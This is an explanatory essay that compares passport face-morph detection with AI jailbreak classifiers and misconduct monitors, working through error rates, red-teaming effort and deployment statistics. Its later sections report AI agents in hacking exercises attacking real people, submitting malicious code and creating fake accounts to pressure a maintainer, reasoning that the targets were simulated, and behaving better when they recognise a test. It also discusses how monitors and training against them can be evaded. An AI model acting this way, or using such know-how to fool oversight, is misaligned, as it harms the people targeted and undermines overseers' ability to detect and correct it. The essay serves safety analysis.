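The seven hours in 2025 were for biological misuse, which companies had defended most heavily, and the six in 2026 were for cyber misuse. The attackers had also improved, so the similar times don't show that progress has stopped. As they worked, AISI's testers could also read the reasoning of GPT-5.6's safety monitor, the exact wording of its policies and the classifiers' verdicts. In earlier biosecurity tests, OpenAI had let them switch off some safeguards to examine the others separately. An outsider with the same skill but none of this access would probably need longer.

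OpenAI's automated testing shows more clearly what fixing a known attack achieves. The company used over 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks, then tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks.

| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, blocking off | 83.6% |
| Best jailbreak, blocking off | 83.0% |
| Best jailbreak, original safeguards on | 10.0% |
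| Best jailbreak, improved safeguards on | 0% |

The first two rows show that this jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability, unlike some of the disguises that Cunningham and colleagues measured. The last two show that OpenAI fixed the vulnerability it had found. But the 0% applies to one known attack, and AISI's testers were still finding others. The figure is comparable to a morph detector's miss rate on morphs made by a program already represented in its training data.

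### Why count hours?

A miss rate on a fixed set is the chance that a classifier misses an attack picked at random from that set, but an adaptive attacker doesn't pick at random. Suppose a classifier misses one attack in a hundred, and that one works for many harmful requests. Anyone who finds it can reuse it with a success rate near 100%. The 1% miss rate doesn't measure how long it takes to find that attack.

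The time an expert needs to find the first working attack measures that difficulty directly. It also reflects weaknesses outside the classifier, such as the software fault in Anthropic's test. A developer can compare it with the time needed to notice and fix an attack.

Fixed test sets are still useful for finding specific weaknesses. On sets chosen to be difficult, OpenAI's monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of high-risk examples in biology but only 80.6% in cybersecurity. The company can use that difference to see where to improve, although neither percentage predicts how long an expert would take to get past the system.

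Time to attack is still "a pretty rough metric", as Davies calls it. If successes come at a constant rate, one success after seven hours is consistent with an average time to success anywhere from two hours to more than eleven days. Several teams would have to attack the same system independently to narrow that range. Teams that find nothing should report their hours too, since leaving them out would make the system look easier to break than it is.

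The figure also depends on who is attacking and with what tools. AISI expects that a beginner would take far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack. But if an expert publishes the attack, everyone else may need only minutes to use it. By February 2026 AISI had automated the search for universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so future testers may need to report computing cost and number of queries alongside expert hours.

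The time to a first success also doesn't show how much harm would follow. AISI cautions that a model's compliance doesn't establish that its answers are accurate or that a novice could use them. Testers often work without the account bans that would interrupt a real attacker. A long time to success could also mean only that the system refuses almost everything, as Anthropic's first prototype often did. A useful report would therefore give the hours to a first success along with the false alarm rate, the testers' access and the quality of the answers they obtained.

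## Evidence from deployment: rare attacks, false alarms and known cases

Researchers made nearly all the attacks described above, which let them count how many the detectors missed. Passport offices and AI developers run their detectors on real traffic, which is almost all legitimate, and learn of an attack only when somebody catches it.

### How the known morphs came to light

In 2013, a year before *The Magic Passport* described the attack, German federal police found that someone had presented a British passport whose photo combined that person's face with the owner's. Biometric Update's *Germany to mandate biometric photos for documents* calls this the first known case.

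In the most often cited case, a member of Peng!, a German activist collective, got a German passport in 2018 with a photo that was half her own face and half that of Federica Mogherini, then the European Union's foreign policy chief. She said that officials never mentioned fraud, according to Vice's *Peng Collective artists hack German passport*. The activists revealed the morph themselves, as part of a campaign against mass surveillance. This shows that a passport office could be fooled, but one application can't show how often that happens.

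The best-documented criminal cases come from Slovenia. Science Norway's *Manipulated photos enable two people to use the same passport* describes a package, sold to Albanian citizens, that included a Slovenian passport with a morphed photo and a route to Canada through Vienna and Warsaw. Matjaž Torkar, a Slovenian police officer, explained in NIST's *Q and A Log Day3* (2022) that the crime group found accomplices by looking for Slovenian citizens who resembled its customers.

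The scheme surfaced in 2020, when police caught several passengers on the same flight. They had all passed through automated gates, but a Polish border guard noticed one of them. The passengers had paid between €15,000 and €30,000 and planned to seek refugee status in Canada, according to Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics, but measures are improving* (2022). Police obtained two of the passports and found that the fingerprints on the chips matched those of a Slovenian owner, which helped to prosecute the owner. Torkar said that all the Slovenian cases were confirmed morphs and that police had identified everyone involved.

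NIST slides citing a November 2022 talk by Torkar give over 40 Slovenian cases since 2020. But a 2022 presentation by Christoph Busch, a biometrics professor in Norway, gives more than 40 for just the 12 months before September 2021. If both are right, police found few new cases in the following year. The smugglers may have stopped or found a better method, or Torkar may have reused an old figure.

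Prince's *Operational Experiences with Biometric Attack Detection* describes suspected morphs among photos sent through an Australian government app for travel authorisations. Some came from emulators, programs that imitate a phone on a computer, and seemed to show different travellers' faces merged into the head of the same man in a yellow shirt. Whenever one of the source photos included glasses, the result had the same thin metal frames with the lower half missing. The Department of Home Affairs still could not be certain that the images were morphs, because it didn't have the originals. Prince thinks the sender was probably trying to get past the app's image-quality check as well as its face matcher, so the purpose may have been different from that of a shared passport.

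Ngan and Grother note that traditional border and immigration work revealed the known cases. Those cases are therefore a poor sample of all morphs. A smuggling ring that sends several customers on one flight is easier to catch than one person who uses a good morph twice a year.

### Why the true number is unknown

When people ask how common morphs are, Busch replies that "no-one can answer this question". The available counts differ too much to all be measuring the same thing.

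| Source of the count | What it found |
|---|---|
| Survey of 20 agencies in 19 countries | About half had found none, the rest one to five each |
| Science Norway, on border inspectors across Europe | Over 1,000 |
| Survey at a NIST conference, on 2024 alone | 10 of 112 respondents had seen more than 200 incidents, and 6 others at least 50 |

The agency survey, reported in Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing*, implies at most about 50 cases in total. The conference survey, reported in Biometric Update's *EAB examines biometric enrollment integrity protections against face morphing*, implies at least 2,300 in a single year. But several respondents could have counted the same incidents, and some may have included suspected morphs like the Australian ones. The agency survey is probably the better guide to what a typical authority has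 confirmed. It is weak evidence of how many cases authorities have missed, especially since people rather than software found most of the cases.

The number of morphs found is the number present multiplied by the share caught. When both are unknown, we can't work out either from a count of confirmed cases. If an office reports that its new detector has found 72 morphs, the detector may have caught 72 out of 100 or 72 out of 1,000.

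Finding no morphs is also hard to interpret. Suppose an office investigates every alert for a year and confirms none. If its detector catches 72% of the morphs in circulation, the office probably received fewer than three, because the chance of missing all three is only about 2%. But if attackers use a program whose morphs the detector catches only 10% of the time, an office that received 28 would still find none about one year in twenty. The office doesn't know which program attackers use, so it can't tell which calculation applies.

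Operators therefore have to measure a deployed detector's miss rate by testing it with known morphs. They can use real traffic to count its false alarms and calculate what share of its alerts are correct, provided that staff can find out whether each flagged image is a morph.

### One real alert in 140

Suppose an authority receives a million passport applications a year, and assume that 100 of them contain morphs. Its detector, like the leading differential detector in NIST's May 2026 results, catches 72% of morphs and falsely flags 1% of genuine photos. It would flag 72 morphs and 9,999 of the 999,900 genuine photos, so about one alert in 140 would be correct.

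The same detector looks very different if morphs are rarer or more common.

| Morphs per million applications | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,390 |
| 100 | 72 | 28 | 9,999 | 1 in 140 |
| 1,000 | 720 | 280 | 9,990 | 1 in 15 |

The last column follows from Bayes' theorem. If *p* is the share of photos that are morphs, *c* the share of morphs caught and *f* the false alarm rate, then

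share of alerts that are real = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When *p* is tiny, this is close to *pc*/*f*. Catching every morph instead of 72% would raise the share of alerts that are real only from 1 in 140 to 1 in 101. Cutting false alarms to 0.1% while still catching 72% would raise it to 1 in 15. Biometric Update reports that experts have suggested error rates of 2% for both misses and false alarms would be good enough for operational use on low-quality morphs. With 100 morphs in a million, such a detector would catch 98, but only one alert in 205 would be real.

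About 10,000 alerts a year is 40 per working day, few enough for one examiner to spend ten minutes on each. But that examiner would see about 139 honest applicants for every morph, and might well stop expecting to find one.

The authority also couldn't estimate the number of morphs by counting alerts. It would expect 10,000 alerts with no morphs and 10,071 with 100 morphs, but chance would typically move the total by about 100 in either direction. Even without chance variation, the authority would have to know its false alarm rate to within less than 0.01 of a percentage point. In NIST's tests, this rate was many times higher for some types of photograph than for others.

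The 72% in the example is for a differential detector, so it doesn't apply to a first-time applicant who has supplied the only photo. It applies more directly at a border gate, but each false alarm there stops a traveller who may have a connecting flight.

### Setting the threshold and running in the background

In their August 2025 guide for NIST, Ngan and Grother explain how to make such a detector useful despite these odds. They base the threshold on the risk of morphs and the review team's capacity. If an agency receives 4,000 applications a day and its team can investigate 12, it can handle a false alarm rate of 12 in 4,000, or 0.3%. If it later has reason to think morphs are more common, it can lower the threshold, but it will need more investigators.

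Ngan and Grother suggest starting with results from outside benchmarks, then adjusting the threshold after tests in the agency's own operations. The second step matters because the agency's photographs may differ from the benchmark's. A detector that flags 0.3% of mugshots may flag 2% of scanned prints, which would send that team 80 cases a day instead of 12.

Ngan and Grother write in the guide's abstract that some detectors "are now accurate enough to have operational utility". Ngan was slightly more cautious in May 2026, when, according to Biometric Update, she said the best ones were very close to delivering operational value. She also said authorities could first run them "behind the scenes" and investigate later whether the flagged cases were morphs.

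This would let an authority measure its real false alarm rate without delaying anyone. It would be less useful for finding morphs, because the traveller would have left the gate by the time staff looked at an alert, too late to take another photograph or check fingerprints. Some alerts would stay unresolved, like the suspected morphs in Australia. The authority could learn more from a trial by investigating a random sample of alerts immediately and adding known morphs to the stream to measure misses.

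### What to do after an alert

At NIST's 2022 conference, one participant asked how police could tell whether a detector's alert indicated an attack or a false alarm. The question log shows no answer, but the 2025 guide gives a detailed one.

Ngan and Grother note that an image file at a passport office may include the name of a morphing program, though a careful attacker would remove it. When staff compare the photo with the applicant's earlier ones, a difference in ear shape or a scar or mole that appears in only one photo can be a clue. None of these differences is conclusive, since people have moles removed or cover them with make-up.

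An office that asks for a new trusted photo should also reject the original application and keep the documents and photos as evidence of possible fraud, but only after it finishes the other checks. Rejecting every application as soon as the detector flagged it would turn away 9,999 honest people in the example above.

If border officers take a second photo of a traveller, they can compare three images: the passport photo, the gate photo and the new photo. For an honest traveller, the two photos taken that day should be the most alike. The passport photo should also match the new photo better than it matches the gate photo, because the new photo is clearer. If the passport photo still matches the new photo unusually badly, and the passport is only a year or two old, ageing is unlikely to be the cause and a morph becomes more plausible.

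Fingerprints can give a clearer answer. Authorities usually take them in person, so a passport with a morphed photo contains only the accomplice's fingerprints. Slovenian police linked a passport to its owner this way. A gate that checked fingerprints as well as faces would have a good chance of stopping the other person in the morph. Ngan has pointed to Singapore's Changi Airport as an example of checking more than one biometric. But the method works only if the passport contains fingerprints and the border authority can read them.

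### Why combine several checks

Ngan and Grother give an example of a passport agency that runs four checks on each photo. It searches for the face among all past applicants, compares the photo with the applicant's own earlier ones, and runs both a single-image and a differential detector. If all four checks indicate a morph, the agency asks the applicant to come in for a new photo or send another.

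The benefit depends on the rule for combining the results. Suppose an agency has two detectors that make errors independently, and each catches 72% of morphs with a 1% false alarm rate. The table again assumes 100 morphs in a million applications.

| Rule | Morphs caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 72 | 9,999 | 1 in 140 |
| Alert if either detector flags the photo | 92 | 19,898 | 1 in 217 |
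| Alert only if both flag it | 52 | 100 | 1 in 3 |

Requiring both detectors to agree removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also lets 48 morphs through instead of 28. Real detectors would gain less, because their errors are not independent. Bad lighting may cause errors in both, and both may miss the same well-made morph. Checks that use different evidence, such as skin texture and fingerprints, are likely to share fewer errors than two detectors trained on the same images.

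In Biometric Update's *Better policy not just innovation will protect against biometric morph attacks*, a speaker named Neisse argues that detectors with apparently excessive error rates may still be useful to border guards who combine them with other signs of risk. For example, if police intelligence about a smuggling route suggests that one passport in 100 on a certain flight contains a morph, about 42% of the same detector's alerts on that flight will be real. But if the guards have no good intelligence and only guess that a group of travellers is suspicious, they will stop more honest people in that group without catching more morphs.

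### Trusted capture removes the opportunity

All these methods are meant to recognise a morph after somebody has submitted it. Trusted capture prevents the applicant from submitting one, so it doesn't depend on knowing which morphing program attackers use or how common attacks are.

| Country | Rule | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Photo taken at the passport office | October 2005 |
| Norway | Photo taken at the passport office | 2005 |
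| Estonia | Photo booth offered as one option | May 2007 |
| Kosovo | Photo taken at the passport office | 2008 |
| Germany | Photo taken at the authority or sent securely by a photographer | May 2025 |

The first four rows come from interviews with senior passport officials in those countries, reported in *Live Enrollment for Identity Documents in Europe* (Kalvet, Karlzén and colleagues, 2018). In 2016, most European countries, including France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom, still let applicants bring their own photos.

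In November 2021, soon after Slovenia's morphing cases, its government took note of a proposal to have the issuing authority take the photo, according to the government's *102nd regular session of the Government of the Republic of Slovenia* (2021). In Belgium, 249 of 398 participating municipalities had received equipment for taking ID photos when Belga News Agency published *Town halls to begin taking ID photos to combat identity fraud*. Professional photographers there called this unfair competition.

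Sweden has the longest record. In the presentation *Benefits with live enrollment in Sweden*, Österlindh (2024), an adviser to the Swedish police, reports that passports took two to four weeks before live enrollment and one week after. The total cost to an applicant hardly changed, at about €40. The number of passport offices fell from 260 to 110, so some people presumably had to travel further. Österlindh also states that the system eliminated morphed pictures. The presentation gives no count of morphs before or after, but the claim is reasonable for morphs in applicant-supplied photos, because applicants no longer supply their own.

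Kalvet and colleagues point out that, even with trusted capture, an inattentive clerk might photograph someone wearing a mask or heavy make-up, or even holding a picture in front of their face. An applicant could also use false documents to get a passport under another name, since trusted capture ensures that the photo shows the applicant but doesn't verify their identity.

The German government's *Effectively preventing manipulation* names face morphing as the reason for its law. But Germany's version leaves more room for morphs than Sweden's, because the Federal Ministry of the Interior also accepts photos from photographers. heise online's *Digital photos only* reports that more than 3,200 photo businesses had registered by the time the rule started. In August 2025, only about half the photos came from cameras at the authority. Fraunhofer IGD's *Digital Passport Photos Offer Better Protection*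 warns that morphing remains a major challenge under the new rule. The institute has an interest in the matter because it develops morph detectors, but the secure channel protects a photo only after the photographer sends it, so it can't stop a dishonest photographer from sending a morph.

Ngan and Grother accept certified photographers as a form of trusted capture if the authority vets them. They rate unattended methods, such as booths and phone apps, as less trustworthy. Australia's app, for example, required a live photo, but people pointed their phones at pictures on computer monitors, tilting them until the app accepted the image. Prince suspects that in most cases travel or immigration agents did this while charging customers for help with their applications.

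Even a perfect system would take years to have its full effect. Germany let local authorities accept paper photos in exceptional cases until the end of July 2025, and a ten-year passport issued that day would be valid until 2035. Border authorities will need morph detectors at least until then, and longer if other countries keep accepting applicants' photos.

Trusted photographs also make those detectors more useful. After 20 years, Swedish police have several such photos of many citizens. If one of them travelled on another country's passport, or a new photo came from a less secure source, the police could check that photo against the trusted ones.

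### The same arithmetic for an AI service

Suppose an AI service handles ten million exchanges a day, of which 100 are serious attacks. It uses two stages like those in Anthropic's production system, where a probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a guard model and the full system flagged 0.05%. Suppose also that the probe sends 95 of the 100 attacks to the guard model and the full system flags 90.

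| | Sent on by the probe | Flagged after both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges per day | 550,000 | 5,000 |
| Attacks among them | 95 | 90 |
| Share that are attacks | 1 in 5,800 | 1 in 56 |
| Human review at two minutes each | 18,300 hours | 167 hours |

In this example, the service would need about 2,300 reviewers working eight-hour days to check everything the probe flagged. Adding the second stage reduces that to 21 reviewers but misses five more attacks. Passport offices can't do this as easily because their second stage often involves an examiner or a new photograph, while a guard model checks an exchange in moments without the user noticing.

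Reviewers could reduce the work further by looking for accounts with several flags. Suppose the ten million exchanges come from 500,000 users who send 20 each. If flags on harmless exchanges were spread randomly across users, an account with three or more in one day would appear only about once every two weeks across the whole service. Nearly every such account would therefore deserve a closer look.

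But false alarms are concentrated among specialists. Suppose biologists send 1% of the service's exchanges and receive 80% of its flags. Their flag rate would be 4%, or 80 times the average of 0.05%, and a biologist who sent 20 exchanges a day would usually have one flagged within two days. A rule that closed accounts after three flags would soon close many biologists' accounts. Someone should check what the flagged exchanges contain before the developer bans anyone.

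### What a published refusal rate leaves out

Anthropic's 0.05% refusal rate, measured on Claude Sonnet 4.5, is useful because it comes from real users. But it is an average over all of them, so it would barely change if the system refused every question from a small group of virologists.

The later figure for Fable 5, under 5%, is not directly comparable with the earlier rate because it counts sessions rather than exchanges. If each exchange had a 0.05% chance of being flagged, about 1% of sessions with 20 exchanges would contain at least one flag. The rest of the difference could come from Fable 5's wider safety margin in cybersecurity and its near-total block on biology at launch. The overall rate does not show how badly that block affected biologists or how much the August update helped them.

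A developer could show these effects by publishing the refusal rate for each field, the number of complaints, and the share of complaints that were justified. Complaints alone would undercount the problem, because some people will rephrase the question or switch to another company's model instead of complaining.

Anthropic's announcement of the two-stage system gives no counts of attacks found in real traffic, flags confirmed by reviewers or accounts closed. Such counts would have the same limits as counts of confirmed morphs, since a thousand closed accounts could mean that a developer had caught nearly every attacker or only a few. But the share of flags that reviewers confirm would show how often legitimate users are flagged for each real attack detected. Anthropic relied on paid red-teamers to estimate misses, which is the right approach when nobody knows how many attacks are in the traffic.

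### Is verified access like trusted capture?

Verified access lets some legitimate users ask questions that a developer's classifiers would otherwise block, once the developer has verified who they are and what they work on. Like trusted capture, it moves part of the security check to an earlier stage, where the developer can examine documents or contact an employer instead of judging a few lines of text.

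It can also improve detection for everyone else. In the example above, the system raises 4,910 false alarms a day. If 80% of these come from biologists, and the developer verifies all of these biologists and handles their requests separately, 982 remain in the general traffic. If all 90 detected attacks are also in that traffic, one flag in 12 is a real attack, instead of one in 56. Ngan and Grother similarly suggest that gates could skip morph detection for passports from countries with trusted capture.

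But verified access gives less control over what is submitted than trusted capture does. In Sweden the police take the photograph, so an applicant can't submit a morph. A verified biologist still writes every request, and can ask for something harmful or use a jailbreak. A developer could prevent this only by withholding the dangerous ability itself, for example by leaving certain knowledge out of the model or blocking a whole subject for everyone. Fable 5's original block on biology came close to this, and was correspondingly disruptive for legitimate users.

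Germany's registered photographers are a closer comparison. The authority checks them in advance, gives them a secure channel and relies on them to send genuine photos. A developer that verifies a company or university likewise relies on it to control who uses the account. The Australian app shows what can go wrong when intermediaries profit from getting other people through a check. A developer would therefore need to keep running its classifiers on verified accounts, perhaps with a higher threshold, and watch for sudden changes in their use.

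Verifying users would make misuse of an AI model easier to trace, which a classifier does not do. The Slovenian accomplices had applied for passports in their own names, so once a border guard noticed one traveller, police could trace and prosecute the passport's owner. Traceability may deter verified users with a career or a licence to lose, but it would do less to deter someone using a stolen account.

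## Whether the lessons transfer to AI safeguards and monitors

The argument for applying results from morph detection to AI safety classifiers has four premises:

1. Both kinds of detector look for a few inputs that somebody has built to pass as legitimate.
2. A detector trained on known attacks learns any consistent difference between them and the legitimate examples, including traces of the method that produced them.
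3. Attackers can use methods of which the developer has no examples.
4. An attack has to do certain things to succeed, and an attacker can't easily hide the evidence of them.

Premises 1 to 3 imply that good results on familiar attacks overstate how well a detector will work in use, so testers should leave whole attack types out of training and report misses for each type. Premise 4 implies that developers should look for evidence of whatever an attack needs to work before they build another classifier on the evidence they already have.

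Experiments on AI systems support these premises. Fomin's probes ranked far more prompts wrongly when the dataset they came from was absent from training, and AISI's testers kept finding new universal jailbreaks. The support for premise 4 is weaker because Anthropic's exchange classifier was a larger model than its predecessor and also had more evidence.

Morph research can't predict a safety classifier's error rate. A detector that catches 72% of morphs gives no reason to expect any particular figure for a text classifier. Morph research is still useful, even though a sceptic could object that safety classifiers can be studied directly, because it allows cleaner versions of the same experiments. Researchers can change the morphing program while keeping the same faces, and they know for certain which images are morphs. By contrast, when Young's guard models did badly on new prompts, the cause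 could have been memorisation, a change of style or doubtful labels.

### Harm depends on policy and context

AI developers don't have labels this certain. Whether a request is harmful depends on the developer's policy and the user's purpose. Under the policy that Alfano and colleagues used for their cyber-misuse probe, developing a security patch is always harmless and stealing passwords is always harmful, but scanning a network is harmful only if the purpose is malicious. A company's security team and an intruder could send the same request for a scan.

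The language model that labelled the data worked through a fixed set of policy questions and left a passage unlabelled when the possible answers led to different verdicts. The probe's 93.1% catch rate therefore covers only passages with a clear verdict, and the probe would probably do worse on unclear ones.

Wrong labels matter most when false alarms are rare. Suppose a test has 100,000 prompts labelled harmless, of which 100 are actually harmful. A classifier with a true false alarm rate of 0.05% flags about 50 of the prompts that really are harmless. If it also flags 90 of the harmful ones, the testers will count 140 false alarms and report a rate of 0.14%, nearly three times the true rate.

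NIST ranks morph detectors on one benchmark, but the case for ranking every company's safety classifier that way is weaker. Companies can have different policies, so two classifiers can disagree about the same request and each be right under its own company's policy. A benchmark would have to supply a written policy for the classifiers to follow or include only requests that nearly every policy treats the same way.

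But the lesson about finding better evidence applies even more strongly to AI safeguards. If two people with different purposes send the same words, a classifier can't tell them apart from those words alone, however well it is trained.

### Fast attempts and fast repairs

A passport applicant gets few attempts, and each takes weeks. At one application a month, 30 attempts would take two and a half years. An attacker on an AI service can automate the work. Alfano and colleagues built an automated attacker that changes its approach when the target model refuses, and tested it against Reflection AI's Beam on 100 harmful cyber objectives. It succeeded on half of them with up to 30 queries per objective, and on 84% with up to 256.

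Alfano and colleagues estimated from recorded attacks that their probe would have cut the success rate on Beam from 8.27% to 0.56%. But attackers who can send hundreds of queries would not stop at the first block, which strengthens the case for testing against adaptive attackers and measuring the effort they need.

In the automated test, however, the model's defences stayed fixed. A real provider can retrain a classifier or ban an account within days, and an update protects every conversation on the service at once, whereas a passport with a morphed photo may stay in use for ten years.

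Providers can also look for attacks before anyone uses them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes the company's goal of building an internal method that finds at least as many jailbreaks as all its bug bounty participants combined. The company compared its automated system with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026, and reported in October that it had met the goal.

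An unfamiliar attack may therefore stay dangerous for less time on an AI service than at a border. But the provider has to notice the attack first, and it can't take back answers the attacker already has, whereas an authority can cancel a passport. The provider also can't update the safeguards on a model that people have downloaded and run themselves.

### More ways to attack with words

A face morph has to look like an ordinary portrait and match two people, which limits what its maker can do. Harmful requests can vary more, since they can be written in another language or in code, framed as a story, or spread over many turns. Testing on attack types left out of training is therefore even more important for text classifiers, but a good result is less conclusive. Nobody has a complete list of attack types, so a classifier that does well on ten unfamiliar ones may still fail on an eleventh.

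Language also gives attackers a way around premise 4. An attacker could ask for harmless-looking pieces through several accounts and put them together elsewhere. A morph-maker can't do this, because both faces have to be in the same photograph.

### When the model is the one to catch

Safety classifiers mostly guard against people who want to misuse a model. Developers also need monitors that catch a model breaking its instructions without anyone trying to make it do so. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report for AISI that draws on 25 expert interviews, divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents, and examines how each could become harder.

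Two months later AISI had an incident of its own, during a hacking exercise that it ran 122 times with several models, deliberately giving them internet access. In 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such action in nine of 43 runs with its model Mythos 5. In the most serious case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the person who maintains the project to accept it. AISI states that no real-world harm resulted.

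In its written reasoning during the attack, the model described the people it was targeting as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested how much this depended on the information the model had in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers added up to 16 statements to that summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with simulated tools and no internet access, or asked it about the maintainer.

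After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. A further section telling it not to attack reduced the attacks to 3 runs in 25. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they answered that an attack would cause harm. A test that only asks a model about its conduct would therefore be a poor guide to what it does.

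Many of Mythos 5's reasons for calling the maintainer simulated were plainly bad. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, even though many human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues list 15 kinds of invalid reason, and all the ones they observed supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this motivated reasoning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) uses the same term for one of two alignment problems behind this incident and earlier ones.

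Such reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it. In a separate incident involving Mythos 5, Anthropic's offline monitor would probably not have raised an alarm because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. But written reasoning can also reveal misconduct. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report on agents that broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI says the reasoning monitor it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

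AISI discovered its own incident through unusual data transfers, so the discovery didn't depend on the model's account of what it was doing. A record of an agent's actions, kept where the agent can't alter it, is closer to the trusted photograph than anything the agent writes, but it doesn't show whether an action was allowed.

Anthropic found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts of its cyber tests, then discovered a fourth in a batch that the search had missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a wider scan looked for signs of internet access in about 481 million transcripts and passed 9.2 million to Claude for review. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is useful evidence, but a scan that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four known ones about one time in sixteen.

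### Models that recognise a test

A morph is the same image in NIST's laboratory as at a border, but a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues encountered this problem when they built 100 simulated hacking exercises to measure how often models would attack somebody outside the task.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason written for not completing an attack |
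|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Not allowed or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Not allowed or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Not allowed or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Not allowed or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Not allowed or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 attacked, but GPT-5.5's result is less reassuring because it might have attacked if doing so had been easier. However, the Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 recognised the exercise as a test of their conduct much more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. So AISI can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better conduct. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the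 cause.

Recognising tests could, by itself, make a model appear much better behaved. Suppose two models would both misbehave in 8% of real situations, and neither misbehaves when it recognises a test. If one recognises 2% of tests and the other 90%, their measured rates of misbehaviour will be 7.8% and 0.8%.

Something similar happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misconduct on Anthropic's existing alignment tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic researchers found a pattern in the model's activations associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted it, the rate of misconduct rose to about 8%. Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal that it has recognised a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026)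 reports signs in Claude Opus 4.6's activations that the model had recognised a test, although it had not written this.

The error can also be an overestimate. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. If it would have been more careful with real targets, its 32% attack rate is too high. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such conduct as important evidence, because Mythos 5 also described real people as simulated.

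Sealed test data doesn't solve this problem, because a model may still recognise a test. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of recent research, reports that training data describing how tests work can raise models' safety scores. It also reports that replaying real conversations measures misconduct more accurately, presumably because these conversations look less like tests.

### Training against the monitor

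A developer can use a monitor's score to train the model it watches, for example by penalising the model whenever the monitor raises an alarm. Suppose the model misbehaves in 100 training tasks and the monitor flags 90. The penalty discourages what the model did in those 90 tasks but not in the other ten. If the unflagged misbehaviour also helps the model complete tasks, training may make it more common. The monitor could end up raising no alarms while the model still misbehaves.

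Passport offices don't do anything like this. The nearest equivalent would be an office that returned every rejected morph to its maker with the detector's score and asked for another. Morph researchers have studied detectors that fail to keep up with new attacks, but not cases where the defender accidentally trains attackers to get past the detector.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that rewarding models for completing tasks may favour reasoning that reaches convenient conclusions, whether or not they are true. Such reasoning could also mislead a monitor, even one the developer had never used in training. Their evidence that rewards have this effect is indirect, since they had no access to the details of training.

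There is still a reasonable case for training against monitors, which removed most of the misbehaviour in the example. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that detectors that withstand adversarial pressure could help produce well-behaved models as well as catch bad ones. An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts that training a model's written reasoning may prove worthwhile even if it makes that reasoning less useful for monitoring.

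The disagreement depends on whether a detector stays accurate while a model trains against it. A developer could check this by keeping a second monitor out of training, much as NIST withholds its test images from developers. The check would work only if the two monitors missed different things.

### Monitoring activations

Written reasoning is good evidence of misconduct when a model needs to write out the steps to do a difficult task, just as a morphing attack needs the second face to work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives reasons to think this advantage for monitors is shrinking. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

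Lindsey argues that this makes activation monitors more urgent. Some already exist for particular kinds of misconduct. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Anthropic also runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

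Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe one such tool, in which a model turns an activation into a written description and a second model tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which encourages descriptions that preserve information but doesn't directly reward them for being true or easy to understand.

Those descriptions are hard to check. Nanda (2025) points out in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* that methods for reading a model's internals have no ground truth to compare with. Morph researchers get theirs by making the morphs themselves, and AI researchers can do something similar by training a model to misbehave in a known way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave automated investigators a model of this kind, and those with the translation tool did better than those without it. But planted misbehaviour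 may leave different traces from misbehaviour that arises in ordinary training. A monitor that finds only the planted kind would have the same weakness as a morph detector that recognises only the morphs made by one program.
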